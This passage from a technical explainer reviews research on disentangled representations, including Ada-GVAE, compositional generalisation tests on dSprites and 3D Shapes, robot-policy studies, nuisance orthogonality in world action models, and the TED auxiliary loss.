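If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.0, the threshold is 2.05, so the method averages the first two latents and leaves the third unchanged. If only position changed but the encoder had spread it over the second and third latents, averaging the second would erase part of the movement and make both reconstructions worse. Training therefore pushes the encoder to put position in a single latent. The threshold is a rule of thumb without a formal guarantee, and it fails if every factor changes at once.

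Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images, using Ada-GVAE and three related methods, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. Ada-GVAE clearly produced more disentangled codes, and usually did best with β set to 1, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. It was competitive even with single-image models that the team had selected using labels. Models with low reconstruction error on the pairs also tended to perform well on later tasks, so researchers could use that error to choose models without labels.

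One of those tasks tested generalisation. For example, a classifier might learn to name shapes from red objects only and then be tested on objects of every other colour. Accuracy was usually lower than in an ordinary test, but it correlated with disentanglement. As with DARLA, the encoder had already been trained on all the colours, so they were new only to the classifier. The pairs were also favourable, because the team generated them from the true factors, changing some and holding the rest exactly constant, which rarely happens in ordinary video.

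### Recordings, actions and smooth generators

Other extra information can also break the symmetry between *c*, *p* and *u*, *v*. Suppose colour and position both have a variance of 1 in one recording of the scene, but in a second recording colour has a variance of 4 and position still has a variance of 1. The covariance of *u* and *v* is 0 in the first recording and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. If the factors must be independent within each recording, *u* and *v* cannot be the factors.

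The recording's label is an auxiliary variable, and a time index or the previous observation can also be one. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarises Khemakhem and colleagues' general condition. The factors must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must come from a sufficiently rich family and change with that variable. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen lists two earlier methods, from 2016 and 2017, that use different kinds of structure in time.

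An agent's own actions can help too, but predicting their effects accurately is not enough. If a push to the left lowers *p* by 1, it raises *u* by 0.7 and lowers *v* by 0.7, and a predictor can learn either rule equally well. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes the general point for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict future representations instead of future images. It proposes making the model capture the causal mechanisms behind the changes, which substantially improved the recovery of individual factors in visual tests.

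How an agent chooses its actions also affects what can be learned from its data. If it always pushes blue shapes left and red shapes right, we can't tell from its data whether the push or the colour causes the movement. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) finds that, when a policy generates the data, recovering the state and recovering the effects of actions depend on separate conditions.

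Some recent theorems need only single, unlabelled images but restrict how the factors produce them. Nguyen and Fu (2025) require each factor to affect a sufficiently distinct aspect of the observations, and the observations to have many more dimensions than there are factors. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, instead assume that the factors are independent and that their probability density has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. The generator and its inverse must be real analytic, a strong form of smoothness that many standard networks satisfy. The factors are then identifiable up to their order, sign and a constant shift.

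The rotation argument fails here because one factor's density has a kink. If colour's density peaks sharply at 0, the joint density of colour and position has a crease along the line where colour is 0. A smooth map can't create or remove a crease, so one of the alternative latents must have a crease along the same line. The impossibility proof converts the factors to Gaussians, but doing that here would require a map that is not smooth enough.

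This is a strong result, but it does not apply to the experiments on the seven datasets, because their factors are uniformly distributed and a uniform density has no kink inside its range. Manring and Huang add that kinks may not help in practice when factors have a bounded range, because smooth networks can approximate the forbidden maps arbitrarily closely.

An agent may also not need full separation. According to *DSReg* (2026), Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA, a type of JEPA, recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, *ẑ* = *Az*, if the factors are Gaussian and certain other assumptions hold. *DSReg* treats the remaining mixture as a defect and aims to recover each factor separately. But if *A* loses no information, the code is still abstract, although its directions for colour and position may no longer be perpendicular.

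## Can disentangled image models handle unseen combinations?

In DARLA's game and Locatello's shape-naming test, the encoder had already trained on the combinations that were new to the policy or classifier. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld combinations from the encoder and decoder as well.

### Squares that never appear on the right

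They used two datasets. In dSprites, a white square, ellipse or heart varies in size, rotation and position on a black background. In 3D Shapes, an object stands in a room, and the factors are its shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. The team removed images at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Removed from dSprites | Removed from 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
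| Recombination-to-element | Small ellipses in the bottom right corner, rotated by 120° to 240° | Cylinders of one size, viewed from one angle, with object, floor and wall all in the second half of the colour range |
| Recombination-to-range | Squares in the right half of the image | Oblong objects in colours from cyan onwards |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half of the image | Floors in colours from cyan onwards |

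The small ellipses are one of the 243 combinations formed by dividing each dSprites factor into three bins. The squares on the right make up about a sixth of the dataset. Squares still appear on the left, and ellipses and hearts still appear on the right, so the training data contain both values the model has to combine.

The team compared an ordinary variational autoencoder, β-VAEs with β set to 8 and 12, and FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih's method) at three penalty strengths. They also trained a decoder with no encoder, giving it the true factor values as input so that its code was perfectly disentangled.

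Every model could reconstruct the withheld images at the easiest level, but none could at the other two, however disentangled its code was. When the withheld image was a square on the right, the less disentangled models drew a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled ones drew a clean shape of the wrong kind, usually the most square-like of the shapes that had appeared there in training. The decoder given the true factor values had a lower average error than the other models, but it also drew the withheld combinations wrongly.

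Success with the ellipses is weak evidence of recombination. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so almost identical images remained in the training data. The cylinders have no near-identical training images, but a model can still approximate them by blending similar ones. Montero and colleagues concluded that all the models, disentangled or not, were generalising by overall similarity.

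Reconstruction may give a model too little reason to recombine factors, so the team designed a task that requires it. The model receives two images and an instruction that names one factor, and must redraw the first image with that factor copied from the second. If the first image shows a heart on the left, the second shows an ellipse on the right, and the instruction is "shape", the answer is an ellipse on the left. Models trained on this task learned fairly disentangled codes, with scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but they failed at the same levels. When the team withheld squares on the right, the average error was 50 on training images and 346 on test images. For extrapolation, it was 32 on training images and 19,139 on test images.

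### Does the encoder or the decoder fail?

The decoder that received the true factor values shows that decoding can fail on its own. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, asked whether encoding fails too. They needed very disentangled codes, so that it would be clear where a new image ought to land, and they got them from a modified version of the same task. The output image's latents are

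*z*ₒᵤₜ = *z*₁ ⊙ (1 − *c*) + *z*₂ ⊙ *c*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the codes of the two images, ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry, and *c* has one entry per latent. An entry of 1 takes that latent from the second image, and an entry of 0 keeps it from the first. If the instruction "shape" always sets the same entry to 1, the encoder has to put shape in that latent and nothing else. One version of the model fixes *c* in this way, and another learns it.

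The table shows results for the fixed version of a Wasserstein autoencoder, which is related to the variational autoencoder but constrains individual codes less tightly. MPI3D is a set of images of a robot arm holding an object.

| Dataset | Withheld combination | Training error | Test error | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares on the right | 2.0 | 45.1 | 0.98 |
| 3D Shapes | Pill shapes in blue or purple | 7.5 | 224.2 | 0.97 |
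| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's positions | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 3D Shapes | Warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls | 5.9 | 32.9 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

The test error was 22 times the training error for the squares and 30 times for the pills, although the codes were almost perfectly disentangled. Of two variational autoencoders trained without squares on the right, the one with the higher disentanglement score (1.00, compared with 0.88) had the larger test error (367, compared with 183).

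The latents showed that the encoder also failed. A square on the right should get the same shape latent as a square on the left and the same position latent as a heart on the right. Instead, the latents for unseen combinations varied more and drifted towards those of training images. The drift was milder for the robot arm.

Training alongside a poor decoder might make an encoder worse, so the team ran two checks. In one, they removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and trained a new encoder on images that excluded squares on the right. In both cases, the encoders still misplaced the withheld images. This violates an assumption behind the arithmetic of abstract codes, which is that an encoder maps a new image to the position given by the equation.

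### Factors that share pixels

The models did much better on new pairings of floor and wall colour. With a learned *c*, the error on 3D Shapes rose only from 5.1 to 6.4, whereas for the pills it rose from 5.9 to 214. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to floor and wall colour affecting separate pixels. A network can therefore learn one rule for each, and both rules still work when the pairing is new. In dSprites, however, shape and position together determine whether a pixel is white, and the team call such pairs of factors interactive.

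They also tried two models that seemed better suited to interactive factors. CascadeVAE has discrete latents for categories such as shape. It still failed, but its code was not very disentangled. LieGroupVAE gives each factor a ten-dimensional subspace and models changes as transformations. It could reconstruct new pairings of floor and wall colour, but not new pairings of shape with object colour or position.

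Interaction is only part of the explanation. How much is missing, and whether training images surround the gap, evidently matter too. In a dataset of circles, horizontal and vertical position jointly determine every pixel, yet a model trained without circles in the middle of the image could still draw them there (its error was 116 in training and 158 in the test). When the missing region was in a corner, the model failed, and its error rose from 114 to 4,313. It also failed when the dataset had two shapes and only one was missing from the middle. The error rose from 130 to 268, and the drawings were wrong.

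Later work had more success with Slot Attention, a different design that divides an image among several "slots", ideally one per object. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), Slot Attention solves recombination-to-range tests that the earlier models failed, but still does poorly in some cases that involve shape.

### Simple readouts and wider codes

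An agent doesn't have to reconstruct the images it observes, so a poor decoder may not matter. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested linear readouts instead. They trained β-VAEs and a variant called β-TCVAE on a random 10% of the images in dSprites and MPI3D, then froze the encoders. They fitted readouts for each factor on 500 labelled images and tested them on the other 90% of each dataset, which contained only unseen combinations.

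On dSprites, four measures of disentanglement were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the readouts' performance. Raising β made generalisation worse, and the best setting was usually a β of 0, which removes the penalty. Readouts often performed better when they used the network layers just before or after the latents instead of the latents themselves. Since a higher β also discards information, these results don't show that disentanglement itself does harm. The random split is also an easier test than withholding every square on the right, because it leaves most test images with close neighbours in the training data.

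Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, used the same kind of test but changed the code, giving each factor a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. They converted FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SAE, an autoencoder that feeds different latents into different depths of its decoder. They also made a single-number version of VCT, a transformer that already used vectors. These are the results for 3D Shapes, with disentanglement measured by DCI:

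| Method | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| SAE | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| VCT | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Vectors improved accuracy in every case, most likely because the wider codes carried more information. Greater disentanglement does not explain the improvement, since β-TCVAE's accuracy doubled while its DCI score halved, and an ordinary autoencoder, with no pressure to disentangle, also generalised better with a wider code. Disentanglement may still have helped somewhat, because among vector models of the same type, the more disentangled ones tended to be better at naming categories, though not at predicting numerical values.

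Yang and colleagues checked that the extra numbers alone were not responsible. Copying each latent of a trained model several times left the readouts' scores unchanged. They also tested artificial codes made from the true factor values, with one number per factor:

| Code | Accuracy | Fit to numerical values (*R*²) | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True values mixed by a random invertible matrix | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
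| True values, rescaled and shifted differently for training and test images | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

A linear readout can undo the mixing, so the code with the lowest DCI score generalises perfectly. In the shifted code, each latent still follows a single factor, but the test images are encoded in the wrong place for a readout fitted to the training images. This fault resembles the one in the encoders that misplaced squares, and the DCI score is high despite it.

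Yang's team did not withhold whole ranges of combinations, so their results don't contradict the earlier failures. LieGroupVAE represented each factor with ten numbers and still failed the harder tests that withheld such ranges.

### A decoder with perfect coordinates

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines why a decoder can fail even with a perfectly disentangled code. The network receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and must draw a blurred dot there in a 28-by-28 image. One version uses 28 input units for each coordinate, and another uses a single unit for each. The training set leaves out dots in a square region, either in the centre or in a corner, but includes every value of *x* and every value of *y*.

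For coordinates in the missing region, the networks drew several dots, some with the correct *x* and others with the correct *y*, each taking its other coordinate from the training images. The networks had memorised training images and were overlaying those that matched either coordinate.

The formula for the dot helps explain this. The brightness of the pixel in column *i* and row *j* is

brightness(*i*, *j*) = *G*(*i* − *x*) · *G*(*j* − *y*)

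where *G* is a bell-shaped curve. *G*(*i* − *x*) alone would draw a vertical stripe, *G*(*j* − *y*) alone would draw a horizontal one, and the dot is where they overlap. A weighted sum of the two coordinates' codes can add the stripes but can't multiply them. The later layers therefore have to learn the multiplication, and memorising the training dots fits the data just as well.

To follow the coordinates through the network, the team measured how each layer's activity changes when *x* or *y* shifts slightly. Their score is

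1 − |*g*ₓᵧ| / (|*g*ₓₓ| + |*g*ᵧᵧ|)

where *g*ₓₓ and *g*ᵧᵧ are the squared sizes of the two changes and *g*ₓᵧ is their inner product, which is zero if they are perpendicular. The score is 1 for perpendicular changes and 0.5 for identical ones. It fell with depth, as did the accuracy of linear readouts for *x* and *y*. The network received separate coordinates and its own layers entangled them again.

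Liang and colleagues found two remedies that both make the network represent each coordinate as a picture before combining them. One changes the architecture to give each of the 56 coordinate values its own 28-by-28 grid of weights. The grids alone did not help. Liang and colleagues also added a low-rank penalty, which favours grids made from only a few row and column patterns, and a variance penalty, which discourages those patterns from singling out particular positions. With both penalties, the grids developed stripes and the network could draw dots even in a missing corner. The low-rank penalty alone helped only slightly, while the variance penalty alone helped a lot but increased the error on familiar positions.

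The other remedy changes only the training data. The team added 28 vertical and 28 horizontal stripes, each showing a single coordinate. A network trained on only these 56 images drew a plus sign at new coordinates. When the training data also included some dots from outside the missing region, the network learned to draw dots inside the region too.

For images *N* pixels wide, 2*N* images of stripes and about 7*N* images of dots were enough for the darkest pixel to be in the right place 90% of the time. With dots alone, the number of images needed grew roughly as *N*³, so doubling the width would require eight times as many images, compared with twice as many when stripes were included.

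This remedy requires images that show one factor without the other. A stripe can have a horizontal position and no vertical one, but an image can't show a square without also giving it a position, so it is unclear what the equivalent training images would be for dSprites. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their approach works universally, and they haven't yet tested it on standard disentanglement datasets.

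### Factors defined by transformations

Another approach is to learn how scenes change. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement in terms of symmetry transformations, such as rotating an object or changing its colour, that alter one property and leave the others alone. The code must divide into subspaces, and each kind of transformation must act on only one of them. Encoding a transformed scene must also give the same result as transforming the code of the original scene:

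*f*(*g* · *w*) = *g* · *f*(*w*)

Here *w* is the scene, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the transformation. In the linear version of the definition, each transformation multiplies the code by a matrix. For example, two latents could encode an object's direction as an angle on a circle, and two others could encode its colour in the same way. Turning the object would then move its code around the first circle without changing its position on the second. Like the circle of colours described earlier, this code is disentangled but not abstract.

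In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, Tonnaer tested whether linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD) helps models handle unseen combinations. Suppose the training images show red arrows pointing in most directions but yellow arrows pointing only up. Tonnaer explains that a model that has learned the transformations "turn by 180°" and "change red to yellow" could combine them to represent a yellow arrow pointing down. A model that has learned only which images are common would have no basis for doing so.

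The experiments included the three difficulty levels from the 2021 study, on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Size and position don't repeat as an angle does, so Tonnaer mapped each of them to 90% of a circle, leaving a gap between the lowest and highest values. The LSBD model had no obvious advantage over ordinary disentangling methods, and both struggled at the harder levels. Training can enforce the equation above only for scenes in the data, so the equation may not hold for a yellow arrow pointing down.

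Tonnaer found that an encoder could place withheld images sensibly even when the model as a whole assigned them a very low likelihood and the decoder reconstructed them poorly. In Montero and colleagues' 2022 study, the encoders also failed. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is unclear how often an encoder handles new combinations that its decoder cannot.

A factored code is therefore not enough unless later layers also use each factor separately, and the usual disentanglement scores measure only the code. Liang's networks failed on unseen combinations even when their inputs were perfectly separated, and Yang's linear readouts succeeded on inputs that were thoroughly mixed. An agent's policy also consists of layers after the code, so it could entangle the factors again, as a decoder can. But the policy's task may be easier, because choosing an action doesn't usually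 require computing every pixel.

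## Do disentangled representations make robot policies generalise?

A disentangled representation might help a robot policy even where it doesn't help a decoder, because the policy has to choose actions rather than reconstruct images. DARLA's robot arm did better with a disentangled encoder than with an entangled one, but that comparison involved only a few encoders. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested 240 encoders and 11,520 policies in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* and found no benefit from disentanglement itself.

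### A finger, a cube and two kinds of novelty

The images come from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020). They show a robot finger with three joints above a bowl-shaped stage that holds a coloured cube. The scene has seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's position in two directions, its rotation and its colour. These are not fully independent, because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset contains a million simulated scenes, less than 0.1% of the 1.5 billion possible ones, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

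Half of the 240 encoders came from β-VAEs trained on single images. The other half came from Ada-GVAE, trained here on pairs of images that differed in just one factor. The encoders varied widely in disentanglement. In the 2020 study, models trained on single images stayed entangled, while 29% of those trained on pairs had DCI scores above 0.99.

Träuble and colleagues froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train policies on their ten latents. The finger had to touch the cube in the reaching task and move it to a target position in the pushing task. The team trained 20 reaching policies for each encoder and 10 pushing policies for each of 96 encoders, then repeated all 5,760 runs with a training change described below. Every policy also received the joint angles and speeds directly, so it needed the image only for the cube's position and orientation.

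The simulator has twelve cube colours. The encoders trained on eight of them, and the policies trained on four of those eight. This let the team test two kinds of shift:

- **OOD1:** the cube has one of the four colours that the encoder has seen but the policy has not.
- **OOD2:** the image is new to the encoder as well. The cube has one of the four remaining colours, a sphere replaces the cube, or the image comes from the real robot's camera.

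OOD1 tests only the policy, because the inputs still come from the encoder's training distribution. DARLA's pink room with hats and cans was a test of this kind. OOD2 tests the encoder and the policy together.

### Disentanglement helped predict the factors

The 2020 study used the same two kinds of shift with a much easier task. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 encoders, then trained small predictors to infer each factor from an image's code. In one version, they trained the predictors only on red cubes and tested them on seven other colours.

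Under OOD1, predictors with more disentangled codes made smaller errors. The correlation was strong for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. It was mild for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain neural networks, here with two hidden layers. The MLPs benefited mainly when the code was almost perfectly disentangled.

The difference between the predictors makes sense. Each branch of a decision tree compares a single latent with a threshold, so trees work best if each factor has its own latent. The first layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of all the latents, so it can learn to undo a rotation or other linear mixing.

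Under OOD2, disentanglement made little difference to either type of predictor. Dittadi (2023) explains in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that even an encoder with perfectly separated factors often got the cube's rotation wrong when its colour was new. Montero's encoders failed similarly when they misplaced squares on the right.

### The policies gained little, and then nothing

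Almost all the policies learned their tasks, so the team could compare how well they performed under the shifts. Dittadi reports the rank correlations between four disentanglement measures and the reward on the reaching task. Two of these measures are SAP, which compares how well the best and second-best single latents predict each factor, and modularity, which measures whether each latent depends on only one factor.

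| Measure | OOD1 | OOD1, adjusted for informativeness | OOD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

Three of the measures had weak positive correlations with reward under OOD1, and none did under OOD2. The adjusted column accounts for how informative each encoder was, meaning how accurately an MLP could predict the factors from its codes. Disentangled encoders tended to be more informative, and policies might have done better with them for that reason alone.

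To separate the two explanations, the team borrowed a method from Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. For each encoder, it finds the five others with the most similar factor-prediction accuracy and subtracts their average score:

adjusted score = score − average score of the five nearest encoders

Here is an invented example with six encoders, using two neighbours instead of five:

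| Encoder | Factor accuracy | Disentanglement | Success | Neighbours' average | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.2 | 60 | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 70% | 0.3 | 63 | 60 | +3 |
| C | 70% | 0.4 | 60 | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 90% | 0.7 | 80 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| E | 90% | 0.8 | 83 | 80 | +3 |
| F | 90% | 0.9 | 80 | 81.5 | −1.5 |

The correlation between disentanglement and success is 0.94 before the adjustment and zero afterwards, because among encoders with the same accuracy, the more disentangled ones do no better. If disentanglement did help, success might be 58, 60 and 62 for A, B and C. The adjusted values would then be −3, 0 and +3, and the correlation would remain.

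In the real data, the adjustment reduced the three positive correlations to between 0.01 and 0.10. Träuble and colleagues conclude that disentanglement did not itself help generalisation in these tasks. The results for pushing were similar. Modularity's negative correlation barely changed, but Dittadi and colleagues had already found that modularity was a poor measure of disentanglement on these images.

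Comparing only encoders with equal MLP accuracy could hide part of the benefit of disentanglement. The accuracy of an MLP trained on 10,000 images depends both on whether the code contains the factors and on how easily the MLP can extract them, and disentangling the code may make them easier to extract. But even without this adjustment, the largest positive correlation for reaching was 0.24, so any hidden benefit must have been small.

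*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measures how easily the factors can be read from a representation separately from how disentangled they are. Its "explicitness" score is high if a simple predictor does about as well as a complex one. Factor values mixed by a matrix, like those that Yang's linear readouts handled well, get the top explicitness score for MLPs. Across 30 encoders, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 simple tasks, while disentanglement had a much weaker correlation. Each task was a weighted sum of the factors or a threshold on one of them, which is close to what explicitness measures. Still, the result fits the robot study, where it mattered whether a network could extract the factors, not whether each had its own latent.

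### Why the policies might not have used the separation

The policies were MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 units, so they had no built-in preference for using latents separately. Träuble and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A different kind of policy might benefit from disentanglement where an MLP does not. The fairness study, which used boosted trees as predictors, gives this idea some support. It tested whether predictions of one factor changed with another, irrelevant factor, and mostly found that disentangled codes gave fairer predictions even after the adjustment.

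The team tried to give the policies such a preference by repeating all the training runs with L1 regularisation on the first layer. This adds the sizes of the layer's weights to the training loss, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If one latent represents only colour, the policy can ignore it without losing other information, but if two latents each mix colour with position, ignoring either one also loses information about position.

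The regularised policies generally performed better under both kinds of shift, although their training rewards fell, especially in pushing. But they did no better with disentangled encoders. For reaching under OOD1, the adjusted correlations with DCI, MIG and SAP were −0.09, −0.09 and −0.18. The improvement evidently didn't come from ignoring a latent that encoded only colour.

The training conditions may also have limited how much disentanglement could help. The policies practised with four colours, and colour never affected the reward, so even policies with a mixed code had some chance to learn which changes in the latents to ignore. Training only on red cubes, as with the red-only policy in the first section, would be a harder test. The results count against a general benefit from disentanglement, but they don't rule out a benefit when training gives the policy no reason to ignore a factor.

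### What did predict success

A cheap test of the encoder worked far better than any disentanglement score. Träuble and colleagues trained an MLP to predict each factor from the code, then measured its errors under the same kind of shift that the policy would face. These are the rank correlations between the reward and factor-prediction accuracy, measured on familiar colours and under the shift:

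| Task and shift | Accuracy on familiar colours | Accuracy under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, OOD1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Pushing, OOD1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Reaching, OOD2 colours | −0.17 | 0.80 |
| Pushing, OOD2 colours | 0.02 | 0.78 |

For OOD2 colours, this correlation also held after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, at 0.59 for reaching and 0.55 for pushing. An encoder could be very accurate on familiar colours and still get the cube's position wrong when its colour was new. For reaching, the cube's two position coordinates were the most predictive factors (0.84 each), which makes sense because the policy already had the joint angles.

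The test is useful because training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training a factor predictor, and a pushing policy takes about ten times as much as a reaching policy. Dittadi recommends training many encoders, testing them on a few labelled images from the new setting, and training policies only on the best ones.

Adding noise to the images during encoder training also helped under OOD2. The team combined fine random noise with smooth patches of light and dark to mimic the uneven lighting in the real photographs. In the 2020 study, the noise made no difference under OOD1, as expected if it helps by making the encoder more robust.

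### A sphere and a real robot

The encoders were trained with a cube as the only object, but 960 of the reaching policies worked surprisingly well with a sphere. When the sphere had one of the policy's training colours, every policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average, while the object's position could vary by 22 cm in each direction. More than 98.5% of the policies came that close with OOD1 colours, and almost 70% did with OOD2 colours.

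The team then ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot without further training, using a red cube in two positions. Many policies got most of the way to the cube. Policies that had done well with OOD2 colours in simulation tended to do better on the robot, as did those whose encoders were trained with noise. The strongest predictor of performance was again factor-prediction accuracy, measured here on real photographs.

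The team used that score to choose 50 policies for a harder test with green and blue cubes, and about 80% of them brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. Because these policies were selected, the figure doesn't show how a typical policy would do. Some pushing policies also succeeded on the real robot, but the team shows example episodes and gives no overall success rate.

### Nuisance orthogonality in world action models

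Newer robot policies often start from much larger pretrained networks. A world action model is a policy built on an image or video generator, called its backbone, and trained both to predict future images and to choose actions. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) look for a geometric property of the backbone that predicts how well the finished policy will cope with nuisances, which are visual changes that shouldn't affect the robot's actions, such as different lighting.

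Their measure, nuisance orthogonality, doesn't require each factor to have its own latent. It measures how far nuisances move the backbone's features in directions that ordinary scenes don't use. Chun and colleagues compute it before any robot training:

1. They pass 40 ordinary scenes through the backbone and average each layer's features over the image, which gives one list of numbers per scene and layer.
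2. In each layer, they find the subspace spanned by the differences between the scenes. With 40 scenes, it has at most 39 dimensions.
3. They pass altered versions of the same scenes through the backbone, 1,200 in all, with changes to the lighting, background, camera position or sensor noise.
4. For each altered image, they calculate the displacement *d*, which is the altered scene's features minus the original scene's features.
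5. They calculate the share of the displacement's squared length that lies outside the subspace, then average it over images and layers.

The formula for the last step is

*q* = 1 − ‖*Pd*‖² / ‖*d*‖²

where *Pd* is the part of the displacement inside the subspace. For example, if a change in lighting moves the features by 3 units inside the subspace and 4 units outside it, *q* is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If *q* were 1, a linear readout that used only the directions inside the subspace would ignore the change completely. If it were 0, the change would look to such a readout like a move to a different scene.

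This resembles the perpendicular directions of an abstract code, but it only separates nuisances from everything else. A backbone could score highly even if it thoroughly mixed the positions of the robot and the objects. The score also counts tiny and huge displacements in the same direction equally.

Chun and colleagues compared the scores with success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that tests robot manipulation under visual changes:

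| Backbone | Nuisance orthogonality | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.594 | 46.5% |
| FlashMotion | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2 without pretraining | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| SANA-Video | 0.742 | 75.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.746 | 77.3% |
| MAGI-1 | 0.750 | 76.2% |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.772 | 72.9% |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.799 | 89.0% |

The nine pairs of averages give a correlation of about 0.91, which falls to 0.79 without Wan2.2. The correlation is about 0.84 when the background changes but only 0.48 when the lighting changes.

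Nine backbones is a small sample, and they are not all independent. FlashMotion and Kiwi-Edit are adapted from Wan2.2, and FLUX.2 appears twice. The version of FLUX.2 without pretraining scores higher than two pretrained video models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score reflects useful knowledge. Part of the score may come from the network's architecture. A random displacement in a space of 3,000 dimensions would score about 0.99, because almost all of it would lie outside any 39-dimensional subspace.

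Chun and colleagues also examined how robot training changed two of the backbones. In a test with different camera angles, training FLUX.2 as a policy increased the variance between ordinary scenes by a factor of 13.4. The displacements caused by the camera grew by factors of only 2.73 inside the subspace and 2.48 outside it, so the camera's effect became relatively less important. With Wan2.2, the variance between scenes grew by a factor of 4.42, while the displacements grew by factors of 5.63 inside the subspace and 3.18 outside it. This fits the Wan2.2 policy's success rate of only 16.4% when the camera moved.

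The study does not control for informativeness. A better pretrained backbone might both separate nuisances more cleanly and represent object positions more accurately, and the more accurate positions alone could explain the higher success rate. The backbones also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and Chun and colleagues describe their results as observational. The robot-finger study had 240 encoders, so it could compare each one with others of almost equal accuracy. Nine backbones are too few for that, but a factor-prediction test on the altered images would at least show whether nuisance orthogonality predicts anything that factor prediction does not.

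## TED and CMID: separating factors while the agent learns

DARLA and the robot-finger study both froze the encoder before the policy started to learn. This is risky because an encoder trained in advance may leave out something the task needs, as DARLA's first encoder left out the hats and cans. Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, add that an agent that acts randomly to collect training images may never reach the situations that matter in a complicated task. A walking robot's encoder, for example, might train mostly on images of the robot lying on the floor.

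The alternative is to train the encoder and policy together, with two losses:

encoder loss = reinforcement-learning loss + auxiliary loss

The first training signal makes the encoder represent whatever helps the agent earn reward. The second comes from an extra task that needs no labels, and the agent can discard the components used only for that task after training. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a task, called TED, to encourage disentanglement.

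### Which observations are consecutive?

TED trains a classifier on three kinds of pairs from the agent's experience:

- an observation and the one that immediately follows it
- two observations from different episodes
- two observations from the same episode that are not consecutive

The classifier has to pick out the consecutive pairs. Properties that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as colours, let it reject pairs from different episodes. They don't help with pairs from the same episode, so the encoder must also represent things that move.

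The pressure to separate these factors comes from the classifier's restricted form:

score = Σᵢ [ |*k*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + *k*′ᵢ*z*′ᵢ + *b*ᵢ| − (*m*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ)² ] + *c*

Here *z*ᵢ and *z*′ᵢ are the values of latent *i* in the two observations, and the other letters are learned numbers. The classifier compares the two values of each latent separately and adds up the results.

For example, let red be −1 and blue 1, and let left be −1 and right 1. In an axis-aligned code, |*z* + *z*′| for the colour latent is 2 if the colours match and 0 if they differ, so one term can detect a change of colour. Now consider a rotated code, in which the first latent is half of colour minus position and the second is half of colour plus position:

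| First observation | Second observation | First latent | Second latent | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, right | Blue, left | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Same |
| Blue, right | Red, right | 0 → −1 | 1 → 0 | Changed |
| Red, left | Red, right | 0 → −1 | −1 → 0 | Same |
| Red, left | Blue, left | 0 → 1 | −1 → 0 | Changed |

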